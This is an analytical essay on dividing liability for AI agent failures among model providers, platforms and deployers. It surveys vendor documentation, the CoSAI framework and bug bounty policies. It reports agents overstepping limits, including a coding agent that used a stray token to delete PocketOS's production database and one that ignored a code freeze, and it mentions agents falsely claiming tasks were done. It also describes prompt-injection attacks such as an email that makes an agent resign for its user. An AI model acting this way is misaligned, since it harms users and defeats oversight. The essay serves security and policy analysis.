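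The bot caused this harm without any dangerous tool, just by sending replies, which was the only job Cursor had given it. The model provider could have trained the model to admit ignorance more often, but only Cursor knew its login policy. Cursor could have limited the bot to written policies or had staff check any answer about a new policy. A Canadian tribunal had already held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a chatbot's wrong answer.

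On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent did this with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted the data. According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a stored access token on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion.

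In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete production data. Railway agreed that the token gave access to the whole account, and conceded that its set-up process had not made the narrower options obvious. The problem was similar to the one with Hardy's compiler, because the token carried permission to delete but nothing in it recorded what it was meant for.

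Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statements. Similar reports have continued, including Landymore's (2026) *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, which describes the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality series.

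### Does blaming the application make more sense here?

Amazon has made the application-layer argument about its own software. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a cloud service interruption in December 2025 by deciding to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. After the interruption, Amazon had made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Gizmodo responded that an agent made the mistake in this case, even though a person could have made it too.

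If the Financial Times was right about what Kiro did, both explanations can be true. The deletion required both the agent's decision and a permission that allowed it, so each was a cause as Porter and colleagues use the term. The permission was probably easier to fix than the agent's behavior.

The application-layer argument is in one respect stronger for accidents than for prompt injection. Willison warns that attackers look for the gaps in a filter, but nobody is looking for them when the harm is accidental. A control that stops 99 per cent of accidental deletions will therefore prevent most of the damage, unless the remaining ones are unusually harmful. A 48-hour delay, a separate test database or a £100 limit on refunds works whatever caused the mistake. CaMeL is less useful here, because its planning model can write a bad plan even when there is no hostile text.

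For the same reason, model providers have less of an excuse when no attacker is involved. If a provider halves its model's rate of destructive mistakes, there is no attacker to cancel the gain by trying twice as often.

Providers also have a clearer duty when a user has set a limit. Lemkin, unlike an attacker, had the right to give the agent orders, and obeying an order to freeze is a basic part of what customers pay for. The high scores Pochampally recorded suggest that current models can usually follow explicit rules in short tests. They may do worse in longer or more contentious tasks, since leading models broke a shop's written refund rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. So a provider can't promise perfect obedience, but a model that ignored clear limits much more often than its rivals would look like a defective component.

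The application-layer argument is weakest for false reports. A developer can check a claim about a refund against the payment log, but a summary of 50 documents or an answer to an unusual question is harder to check. Customers then depend on the model's accuracy and on the provider's willingness to publish error rates, especially because bug bounties often exclude hallucinations. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's recent system cards include scores for false claims that a task was completed, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists such claims among the problems found in coding work.

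The deployer may not control the application, even when that is the right place for a fix. Lemkin could not redesign Replit's databases, and PocketOS could not add a delay to Railway's API, though it could have kept a powerful token away from the agent. The duty to restrict destructive actions therefore falls first on the company that sells an agent with access already switched on, and on the deployer when it grants more access. Asking the user to approve each action doesn't fulfill that duty, because people approved many dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

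## How vendors' documentation, frameworks and contracts divide responsibility

Many vendors publish a shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between the vendor and its customers. The idea comes from cloud computing, where the division is fairly simple. The vendor secures the buildings, machines and network, and the customer secures whatever it runs on them. A language model is harder to assign to one side because the vendor supplies it, but it works inside the customer's application, so its mistakes look like the application's.

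### Amazon's comparison with SQL injection

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to several companies' models through its Bedrock service. *Prompt injection security*, a page in AWS's Bedrock manual, calls prompt injection "an application-level security concern" and makes customers responsible for preventing it. AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure and the Bedrock service itself. The page still had this wording in June 2026.

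AWS justifies this division by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases. It argues that AWS supplies secure database engines and that customers are responsible for preventing SQL injection in their own applications.

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose the shop's website lets customers look up orders by email address, and its code pastes whatever a visitor types into a command:

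```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '[the visitor's text]'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the code sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?
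```

The database fixes the structure of the command before it uses the visitor's text, so it treats that text only as a value to compare, whatever the wording. It looks for a customer whose email address is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

A language model has no such placeholder, because the chat template joins the customer's email and everything else into one sequence of tokens. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it can lead experienced developers to expect a fix that doesn't exist.

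The measures AWS recommends show the difference. It tells customers to remove or escape special characters, but the hidden refund note is ordinary English with nothing to escape. Checking that input has the expected format works for an order number but not for a complaint. Parameterised queries protect the shop's database from SQL injection but don't protect the model's input. Testing can reveal that the agent obeys hidden notes, but the shop can't retrain the model afterwards. Least privilege is the most dependable measure on the list, though it only limits the damage from injections and doesn't prevent them.

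The comparison with SQL injection also fails as an argument about who is responsible. It is fair to blame a developer who leaves a website open to SQL injection, because the database already supports a remedy that the developer could have used. Bedrock's customers have no equivalent remedy. If a duty should fall only on someone who can fulfil it, as Porter and colleagues hold, customers can have a duty to limit prompt injection but not to prevent it.

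AWS can't retrain other companies' models, which is a good reason not to place the duty on it as a platform provider, but its customers can't retrain them either. On the page, AWS mentions the company that trained the model only when advising customers to check that company's documentation for model-specific guidance. A division of responsibility inherited from cloud computing covers the platform provider and the customer, but the company that can change the model's behaviour may be a third party.

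AWS sells some optional protections. Customers can attach a guardrail, a filter meant to detect attacks, and can enable a default prompt that has a model check whether the user's input is safe. As with other filters, a persistent attacker could often get past them.

### How both sides can cite the NCSC

David C points out that attacks on databases continued long after the remedy was available. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults and approaches. He worries that companies are now adding language models to most applications in the same way.

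People who want to hold the model provider responsible can quote his statement that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. He attributes the problem to the model, whereas AWS treats it as a problem in the application.

People who want to hold the deployer responsible can quote the same post. David C calls prompt injection a "class of application vulnerability" that arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted text and rely on a boundary between the two that doesn't exist. He tells the organisations that own the risk to manage what remains of it by designing, building and operating their systems carefully, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop injection.

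The first passage is about what causes the flaw and the second is about who has to limit its effects, so the two don't conflict. Neither settles who should pay for a loss. Model providers also can't use the post as an excuse to stop improving their models, since David C includes training among the approaches researchers are pursuing to reduce the risk.

His account of the 2010s suggests that, if better defaults helped make SQL injection rare, the improvement came partly from better tools and not only from developers taking more care. A platform provider would follow that example by leaving its filters on unless the customer turned them off.

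### Microsoft, Google and the industry's own forum

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security, so the customer's share of the responsibility depends on what it buys.

| What the shop buys | What the shop secures | What Microsoft secures |
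|---|---|---|
| A finished assistant, such as Copilot | How staff use it, and the data they give it | The application, the platform and many built-in controls |
| A hosted model on which to build an agent | The agent and how people use it | The platform, including a built-in safety system |
| Rented servers for running its own model | The model, the data and the application | The infrastructure |

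Microsoft accepts more responsibility than AWS does. Microsoft says a platform needs a safety system that filters harmful instructions before they reach the model, and that its own hosted service has one. It says the application needs another system to inspect the content sent to the model and any exchanges with other software. Microsoft's filter and the shop's could therefore both check a hidden refund note.

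But the scheme doesn't cover what happens when the note gets past both. Somebody filters each message as it arrives, while the model's tendency to obey the note comes from training that finished months earlier. If duties follow tasks, whoever did that training would be responsible for it. Yet under Microsoft's division of responsibility, a shop that runs an open-weight model on rented servers manages the model's security, even though another company trained it. The shop can choose which model to run and can train it further, but it may lack the skill to make it much more resistant.

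Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because they require the least expertise and responsibility. This is sensible advice for small organisations, though they also give up control.

For customers who do build agents, Microsoft places more emphasis on the application. It argues that as agents become more autonomous, their security depends less on the model alone and more on how developers assemble and constrain them. In a note on its agent-building service, Microsoft also makes customers responsible for complying with all laws and safety standards that apply to their agents, including agents built with its catalogue and sample code.

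Google's guidance has grown less like AWS's over time. An early summary of its Secure AI Framework used SQL injection as a precedent whose mitigations organisations could adapt. A 2025 paper on the framework instead lists prompt injection among the vulnerabilities unique to AI systems. The framework's risk map treats data, infrastructure, model and application as separate components. Listing the model separately makes it harder to treat every weakness as a fault in the customer's code.

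The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, calls agent security a shared responsibility in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The brief lists more responsible parties than most vendors' documents do, including companies that host services an agent uses, as Railway did in the PocketOS case. It also says that developers of the underlying models "have ongoing work to do" to defend against prompt injection, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's view that the problem is at the application level.

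### What OpenAI and Anthropic do for their own products

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post about its web browser, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The browser has an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI compared injection to scams aimed at people, which also persist. Its test results for GPT-6 Astra have since been much better, which is consistent with the statement because a low failure rate is not a complete solution.

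The post describes an attack that OpenAI itself found. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write a resignation letter. The user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent reads the attacker's email, follows the instructions, and resigns on the user's behalf.

OpenAI found the attack with a model it had trained to attack the browser's agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked, releases the new version to every Atlas user, and uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

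Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that this kind of testing catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Eriksen wanted clearer limits on what the agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. Those are mostly application controls, but OpenAI has to build them for Atlas because it makes both the application and the model.

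The advice that OpenAI and Anthropic give to customers who build their own applications is different.

| Company | What it does for its own products | What it advises customers to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains the agent against new attacks, monitors for attacks across its users, and checks before sending some data to outsiders | Test the application with hostile input, have people review outputs, and limit how much text users can enter |
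| Anthropic | Trains the model against injections, scans untrusted content, and employs people to attack its browser agent | Put outside material only in tool results, screen it with a smaller model, restrict the agent's access, and test the agent |

Some of the difference is unavoidable, since only the developer knows what its application should do. Customers also benefit from the training a company gives a model it sells through its API, but they don't automatically get its other protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it tested the model in its browser extension. Attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time without safeguards and 1.4 per cent with the newest ones. Moving from the previous model, Sonnet 4.5, had only cut the rate from 13.8 to 8.0 per cent. A customer who built a browser agent on Opus 4.5 would get the better model but would need to find its own substitute for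 most of those safeguards. Anthropic's computer-use tool is a partial exception, because the company runs additional detectors on screenshots.

Customers are also at a disadvantage when they follow the advice to test. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends checking whether someone can easily redirect the application through prompt injection. OpenAI's attacking model learns from the target agent's reasoning, which the company does not show to outsiders. OpenAI calls this an "asymmetric advantage" over external attackers. Customers can't see that reasoning either, so their tests will probably miss weaknesses that OpenAI could find. Central testing also takes less work overall, because 10,000 customers would otherwise have to look for many of the same weaknesses.

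OpenAI's guide says that restricting how much text a user can enter helps avoid prompt injection. A limit might stop a long attack typed into a chat window, but it wouldn't stop the refund note, which is one sentence long and arrives in an email.

### A clerk who gives refunds

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives better advice for the shop. It compares an agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds and knows that some customers will lie. The employer gives the clerk rules but expects someone to fool the clerk eventually, so other systems limit the size of refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human would need in the same job and build those.

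OpenAI emphasises controls because of its own experience. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that used a plausible work email about restructuring, which claimed that the user's assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee and submit the details to an outside address. In OpenAI's tests, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says that filters usually miss such messages, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie and the filter often lacks the context. In ChatGPT, the company therefore also checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and if so, either asks the user or blocks it.

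The comparison supports refund limits, but it is less useful for deciding who should bear the loss. The shop can't retrain the model the way an employer can retrain a clerk who is too trusting. Clerks also differ, so a letter that fools one will not fool all of them, whereas one email could fool many agents built on the same model. Only the model provider or the platform provider is likely to see that pattern.

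OpenAI does identify one choice that belongs to the customer, which is what model to use. It expects the most intelligent models to resist manipulation better than people do, but adds that using one is not always feasible or affordable. A shop that picks a cheaper model is accepting some extra risk, provided it can find out how large the risk is.

### Anthropic's two descriptions of the risk

Anthropic's developer guide, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, begins by describing Claude as "inherently resilient" to such attacks, then gives detailed instructions for strengthening an application. One is to put outside text inside JSON, a structured format that marks where each piece of text begins and ends. According to the guide, this makes it "unambiguous" that an email is data.

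JSON is unambiguous to ordinary software, which can use the format to find the end of the email, but the model still reads all of it as tokens. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Anthropic (2026) wrote that an agent "has no reliable way to distinguish" legitimate tool output from instructions hidden within it. Both documents recommend restricting what the agent can reach. A developer who follows all the advice should be reasonably well protected, but one who reads only the passage on JSON might trust the format too much.

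Anthropic is more consistent about who should act. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* separates an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, its tools, and the environment where it runs. A well-trained model can still fail if one of the other parts is too permissive. The company says its safeguards are "not a guarantee" and asks customers to consider carefully which tools, data and permissions they provide. It also says shared benchmarks and standards do not replace the work model developers have to do.

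Deployers' duties are set out more precisely than model developers'. In its submission, Anthropic says deployers should isolate the agent, grant it as little access as possible, watch for unusual behaviour, validate inputs and outputs, and keep logs. It says model developers "have work to do on robustness". An auditor could check whether a deployer keeps logs, but could hardly check whether a developer has done enough work on robustness. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is equally vague about developers' duties.

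### The Coalition for Secure AI's division

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the technical standards organisation OASIS Open, published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* on 26 May 2026. The framework adds the model provider as a separate layer and aims for exactly one accountable party for each component. In charts like CoSAI's, the accountable party answers for the result, even if another party does the work.

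The framework's main example is an injection that gets past a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal information from a database. CoSAI divides accountability as follows.

| Party | Accountable for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The base model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting known weaknesses |
| Platform provider | Infrastructure protections, such as isolating one customer's processes from another's |
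| Application developer | Guardrails, input validation and controls on access to data |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and responding to incidents |

This directly contradicts AWS's page, because it makes the company that trained the model responsible for part of the problem. CoSAI also notes that AWS had published no AI-specific shared responsibility model. After an incident, the division would help the parties work out which layers' controls failed and who has to repair each one, instead of arguing over a single culprit.

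An appendix seems to support the opposite conclusion. It lists the kinds of text that make up a model's input and who is responsible for each, depending on what the customer has bought.

| Part of the input | Rented infrastructure | Managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
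| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agent platform | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

In this table, the model provider is responsible only for the last row. CoSAI explains that the table covers responsibility for the "state" of the inputs, meaning what goes into the model, whereas the earlier example covers how the model reacts. The two passages are compatible because the shop can be responsible for screening an email while the model provider is responsible for how readily the model follows instructions in it. A vendor could cite the table to argue that the refund email was the customer's problem, but that argument would overlook this distinction.

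They are harder to apply to the email. If the shop uses a finished application, the shop is responsible for the email if it counts as user's text, and the application developer is responsible if it counts as a retrieved document. An email that the agent fetches from an inbox could be either, and CoSAI's rule of one accountable party doesn't settle which it is. No one at the shop controls what a stranger writes, so responsibility for the email's "state" can reasonably mean, at most, filtering it, labelling it or keeping it away from the agent.

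CoSAI is more seriously inconsistent about open-weight models. Its main example makes the model provider accountable for the base model's susceptibility. But when customers run a model on rented infrastructure, CoSAI gives them "complete responsibility for model safety and security" and full accountability for the model's behaviour. A shop that downloads a Llama model would then be responsible for a weakness that Meta's training produced. A sensible reading is that Meta is responsible for the model as released, and the shop for its choice of model and any changes it makes. CoSAI doesn't state this, and its summary table adds to the confusion by marking layers as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed" when the customer rents infrastructure.

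The framework also shifts accountability as agents become more autonomous. Users are accountable for an agent that acts only when they start each step, and the application developer is accountable for one that works under supervision or needs its plan approved. For the most autonomous agents, the developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform, despite the rule that only one party should be accountable. Surprisingly, the model provider doesn't appear in this sequence, even though more depends on the model's behavior when nobody reviews an agent's actions.

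### What an accountable model provider has to do

CoSAI makes model providers responsible for testing their models against known attacks, publishing model cards that describe known weaknesses, documenting each version, and running a process for disclosing vulnerabilities. The minimum evidence a customer should request includes the model card and the results of adversarial tests.

Providers have no duty to reach a particular attack success rate, or to improve a poor one by a certain date. In Anthropic's coding tests, the stronger attacker succeeded more than four times as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Claude Sonnet 5. A provider could meet the documentation duty by publishing either result. A provider that is accountable for a model's susceptibility therefore has to do little more than measure and disclose it.

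Disclosure is still useful if it lets customers compare models, but Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection. Companies use their own methods, and nobody verifies the results independently.

The phrase "known weaknesses" is also vague. A provider could write in its model card that prompt injection remains unsolved, which would be true of every model and wouldn't help the shop decide how much money to put at risk. To set a refund limit, the shop needs an attack success rate, the test conditions, and new figures whenever the provider changes the model. CoSAI's requirement to document versions could meet the need for new figures if providers included fresh test results each time.

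CoSAI's framework sets no penalty for a provider that ignores these duties. CoSAI expressly leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and organisations' own policies. It advises companies to review their vendor contracts, add the division of duties, and make sure the contracts also cover consequences. For the most autonomous agents, it recommends clauses that hold the agent platform accountable for the agent's decisions.

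### What a contract has to settle

A large bank may be able to negotiate such clauses, but a small shop usually accepts standard terms. Neither AWS's page on injection nor the guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic offers compensation to a customer whose agent follows an attacker's instructions. Whether the shop can recover its £400 under a contract depends mainly on three kinds of clause, any of which could cover prompt injection without naming it.

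If a provider warranted that no more than 1 per cent of attacks in a specified test would succeed, a customer could check this and make a claim if it was false. A warranty that the service will work as documented is much weaker, because the provider may already have warned in the documentation that the model can follow hidden instructions. Candid statements such as OpenAI's help customers plan, but also make it harder for them to argue that the provider promised immunity to attack.

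Warranty claims are even harder when there is no attacker. In its submission, Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to email but passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A user tells another agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only that person's emails from the last month, and the agent deletes everything in either group. Anthropic says that these failures are neither conventional bugs nor user errors, and that the agent stays within its permissions. If nothing malfunctioned, a customer may struggle to show that the vendor broke a promise about how the product works.

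An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring. It matters if the hijacked agent reveals a customer's address and that customer sues the shop. An indemnity limited to copyright claims would not help, so the shop needs to check which claims the clause covers and whether the shop must indemnify the vendor for claims arising from its own application. That second obligation could make the shop pay for a weakness in the vendor's model.

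The third clause is a liability cap, which limits how much the vendor pays. The earlier invented example suggests that a well-chosen cap could encourage both the provider and deployers to take care. In that example, each of 10,000 deployers suffers one hijack a year, at a cost of $5,000. The provider can halve the number of hijacks for $3 million, and each deployer can restrict its agent for $1,000.

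Suppose the contract makes the provider cover up to $800 of each customer's hijack losses per year. Training prevents 5,000 hijacks and saves the provider $4 million, so it is worth its cost. Each deployer bears any losses above $800. If restrictions cut the loss per hijack from $5,000 to $1,000, they save a deployer $4,000 per hijack, or an average of $2,000 a year after the training, so the deployer pays for them. If they cut the loss by only 30 per cent, they save $750 a year and the deployer sensibly does without them.

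Both results match the cheapest combination of precautions, which splitting losses by a fixed percentage could not achieve when restrictions worked well. The cap does better because it makes each party pay for what it controls. The provider pays a fixed amount for each hijack, so it has a reason to make hijacks rarer, while the deployer pays for any damage beyond that amount and has a reason to limit it. Under the cap, a court also doesn't have to decide whether either party took reasonable care.

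If the cap is below $600, the training saves the provider less than $3 million, so the provider has no financial reason to pay for it. If the cap is above $3,000, deployers no longer gain enough from even effective restrictions to justify them. A cap set at a year's fees would fall between these amounts only by chance. It would be far too low for a shop that pays $200 a year and far too high for a retailer that pays $200,000.

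A liability cap also has no effect unless another clause or the law makes the provider liable. The shop would then have to prove that an injection caused the refund, which requires logs of what the model read and which tool calls it made. If the shop bought a finished assistant, the vendor may have the only copy of those logs.

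## What vulnerability reporting policies accept and exclude

A contract helps the shop only after it has lost money, but someone may find the weakness and try to report it before then. Many vendors publish rules on which reports they want. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outside researchers what they may test and where to send their findings, and a bug bounty also pays them. These rules are evidence about responsibility, because a vendor that pays for reports of a flaw is treating the flaw as its own to deal with. A refusal to pay is harder to interpret, since the vendor may have no use for the information.

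### A survey of 264 vendors

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They drew the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm, and merged each company's products into one entry. The categories ranged from model providers and coding assistants to data-science platforms. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

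The researchers searched bounty platforms such as HackerOne, the standard files where websites list security contacts, and the wider web for each vendor's policy. For 96 vendors, or 36 per cent, they found no way to report a flaw. Another 40 per cent ran a bounty, 16 per cent had a policy without rewards, and the rest gave only a contact address.

They then sorted the text of the other 168 vendors' policies into 15 standard elements, such as scope, eligibility and rewards. Only 48 vendors, 18 per cent of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided what those vendors wrote about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled 100 randomly chosen passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One researcher labelled the rest.

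Model providers were more forthcoming than other vendors. Nearly half of them mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8 per cent had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of data-science platforms. The table shows how often policies included or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
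| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most consistently accepted flaws they described by their harm to a system, such as exposing data. They were less consistent about flaws they described by technique, and they usually rejected flaws that consist only of what the model writes. An injection that exposes customer records could fit the first or fourth row, so a vendor that never mentions injection might still accept it.

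These counts are very small. At most 14 of the 264 vendors took a position on prompt injection by name, and if two of the ten that accepted it excluded it instead, the share accepting it would fall from 71 to 57 per cent. Several vendors also accepted a type of flaw only in certain circumstances, which a simple in-or-out count doesn't show. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and vendors have been rewriting them quickly. Of the 205 AI-related changes that Piao and colleagues traced back to 2018, most concerned scope or eligibility.

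### Why vendors exclude flaws

Some vendors gave reasons for their exclusions, and Piao and colleagues counted how many vendors gave each one.

| Reason | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated impact | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with no measurable effect on security |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues acceptable behaviour for a language model |
| Others can't reproduce it reliably | 5 | Meta |
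| The risk is low enough to accept | 4 | GitHub describes a trade-off between security and usability |
| Nobody can patch it | 2 | OpenAI |

Only two vendors argued that a patch is impossible, though this reason is the most relevant to prompt injection. The most common reason was lack of impact, which would no longer apply if a researcher showed that the flaw had caused harm.

The second reason is more troubling for customers. If a vendor expects its model to follow hidden instructions some of the time, it learns nothing new from a report that the model did so. But the shop may have connected a refund tool without knowing that the model could do this.

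Most vendors gave no reasons because they had no AI-specific rules. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent and 103 as restrictive, but 96 of the restrictive ones had no reporting channel. Only seven explicitly refused all reports about AI. The most common obstacle for researchers is therefore not knowing whether anyone will accept their report.

### How four large vendors set their rules

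Google has tied payment to a flaw's consequences since it first wrote reporting rules for AI. Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that a victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets. It also accepted reports of injections into tools whose answers are used to make decisions directly affecting victims. It excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session.

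In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, which Google treats as content problems that users should report through its products. But Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, or that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other is an injection that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

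The exclusion is consistent with the examples because it covers only reports showing that Google's model obeys planted text. Google will pay if that obedience lets an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't.

OpenAI's position has changed more. Its first bug bounty, launched in April 2023, excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a verifiable effect on the security of a service, as TechTarget reported. Piao and colleagues later placed OpenAI among the vendors that direct AI issues to an unpaid channel. That description is now out of date, because OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that don't qualify as conventional security flaws.

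The new programme covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50 per cent of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* put the top reward at $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible issues reported with clear recommendations for reducing the risk.

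OpenAI also accepts reports that one of its agents performs some other potentially harmful action, if the harm is plausible and material. This is one of the few rules that could cover accidents as well as attacks, because it doesn't explicitly require an attacker. An agent that deleted a live database while tidying up might qualify. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top payout in its bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

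Microsoft (2023) published a severity scale to give its engineers and outside researchers a common way to discuss the impact of AI flaws. In the November 2024 version, Microsoft rates an injection as Critical if it steals another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user without the user doing anything, and as Important if the user has to click something. An injection that only changes the model's output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately.

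Microsoft's example of an injection is text from an untrusted source that the model wrongly ranks above the system prompt. This is a model-level flaw, but it can be rated Critical or have no security rating, depending on what the application allows next.

Anthropic's rules are the least clear about prompt injection. Its public bounty policy of 7 May 2026 covers vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks researchers to report by email instead. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection. If hidden text got Claude Code to run a command without the required approval, the failed approval step would be a defect in code. But if the text got the agent to misuse a permission the user had already given it, Anthropic could reasonably call the result a model response.

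The policy does make users responsible for one risk. If they turn on the mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking, other software on the machine may then run an edited file. Anthropic does not count this behaviour as a vulnerability.

### Payment for effect

Despite these differences, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft follow much the same rule. They reward or rate an injection based on its effect on a victim, not on whether it shows that the model is susceptible. Anthropic's policy is compatible with that rule but doesn't state it.

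| What the researcher shows | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes only what the model writes | Excluded | Excluded unless it causes harm | Content issue | Probably excluded |
| Planted text makes the vendor's agent leak a victim's data or act against the victim | Eligible | Eligible if it works half the time | Critical or Important | Not specified |
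| A user jailbreaks the model in their own session | Excluded | Excluded, apart from private campaigns | Content issue | Excluded, apart from separate programmes |

The rule is sensible because victims care whether an attack succeeded, and vendors can compare injections with ordinary software flaws by what each lets an attacker do. It also fits Thacker's view that the vulnerability is usually whatever the application lets the model do after an injection.

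However, the rule works badly for applications whose output is a judgement. Suppose a hidden line in a CV makes a recruiter's assistant recommend the applicant. The attack leaks no data and triggers no privileged action, so it would count as a content issue on Microsoft's scale. Google's 2023 criteria would have covered it if the recommendation was used to decide who got the job, but SecurityWeek's list of effects covered by the 2025 programme includes nothing similar. Protection here depends mostly on the vendor's model, as in Thacker's security-log example, yet the rule gives vendors the least outside information about these cases.

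OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold has a similar effect. An injection that works one time in ten falls far below it, but could still do a lot of damage if an attacker sent it to many inboxes. The threshold makes reports easier to check, since a reviewer will usually see the attack work within a few attempts. But less reliable attacks aren't hard to confirm with automated tests. If attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-ten attack succeed at least once. A lower threshold for attacks that are easy to repeat would match the risk better.

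### A flaw found in the shop's own agent

Suppose a researcher, testing with the shop's permission, finds that white text in an email makes the refund agent pay a stranger. This happens in the shop's application, and the four vendors' rules mostly cover their own products.

OpenAI's safety bounty covers agents such as Codex and its Atlas browser. Google's tiers cover features in its own products, such as Search and Gemini. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover Google Cloud products that handle reasonably sensitive data. That would include a fault in the hosting service, but probably not one in an agent that a customer built on it. Microsoft's scale applies to its own products and services. Until May 2026, Anthropic had a separate disclosure programme that expressly excluded both systems that third parties own or operate and adversarial testing of its models (Anthropic,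 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic make partial exceptions. OpenAI accepts flaws in connectors, which link its products to outside services, if they can cause material harm. A shop that connected its refund system to ChatGPT might therefore be covered, while a shop with its own agent is not. Anthropic's current policy allows a discretionary $100 reward for a flaw that a third party fixes in coordination with Anthropic. That could apply to a flaw in a customer's application, but the reward is small for the work involved, and the policy still excludes issues with model responses.

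The researcher could try to reproduce the attack in one of the vendor's products, but it may fail there because the product's extra safeguards could hide a weakness that still affects every customer without them. Showing that the same text hijacks ten different customers' agents would be much better evidence of a model-level flaw than one success in a browser. None of the four vendors' rules clearly offers a reward for that evidence.

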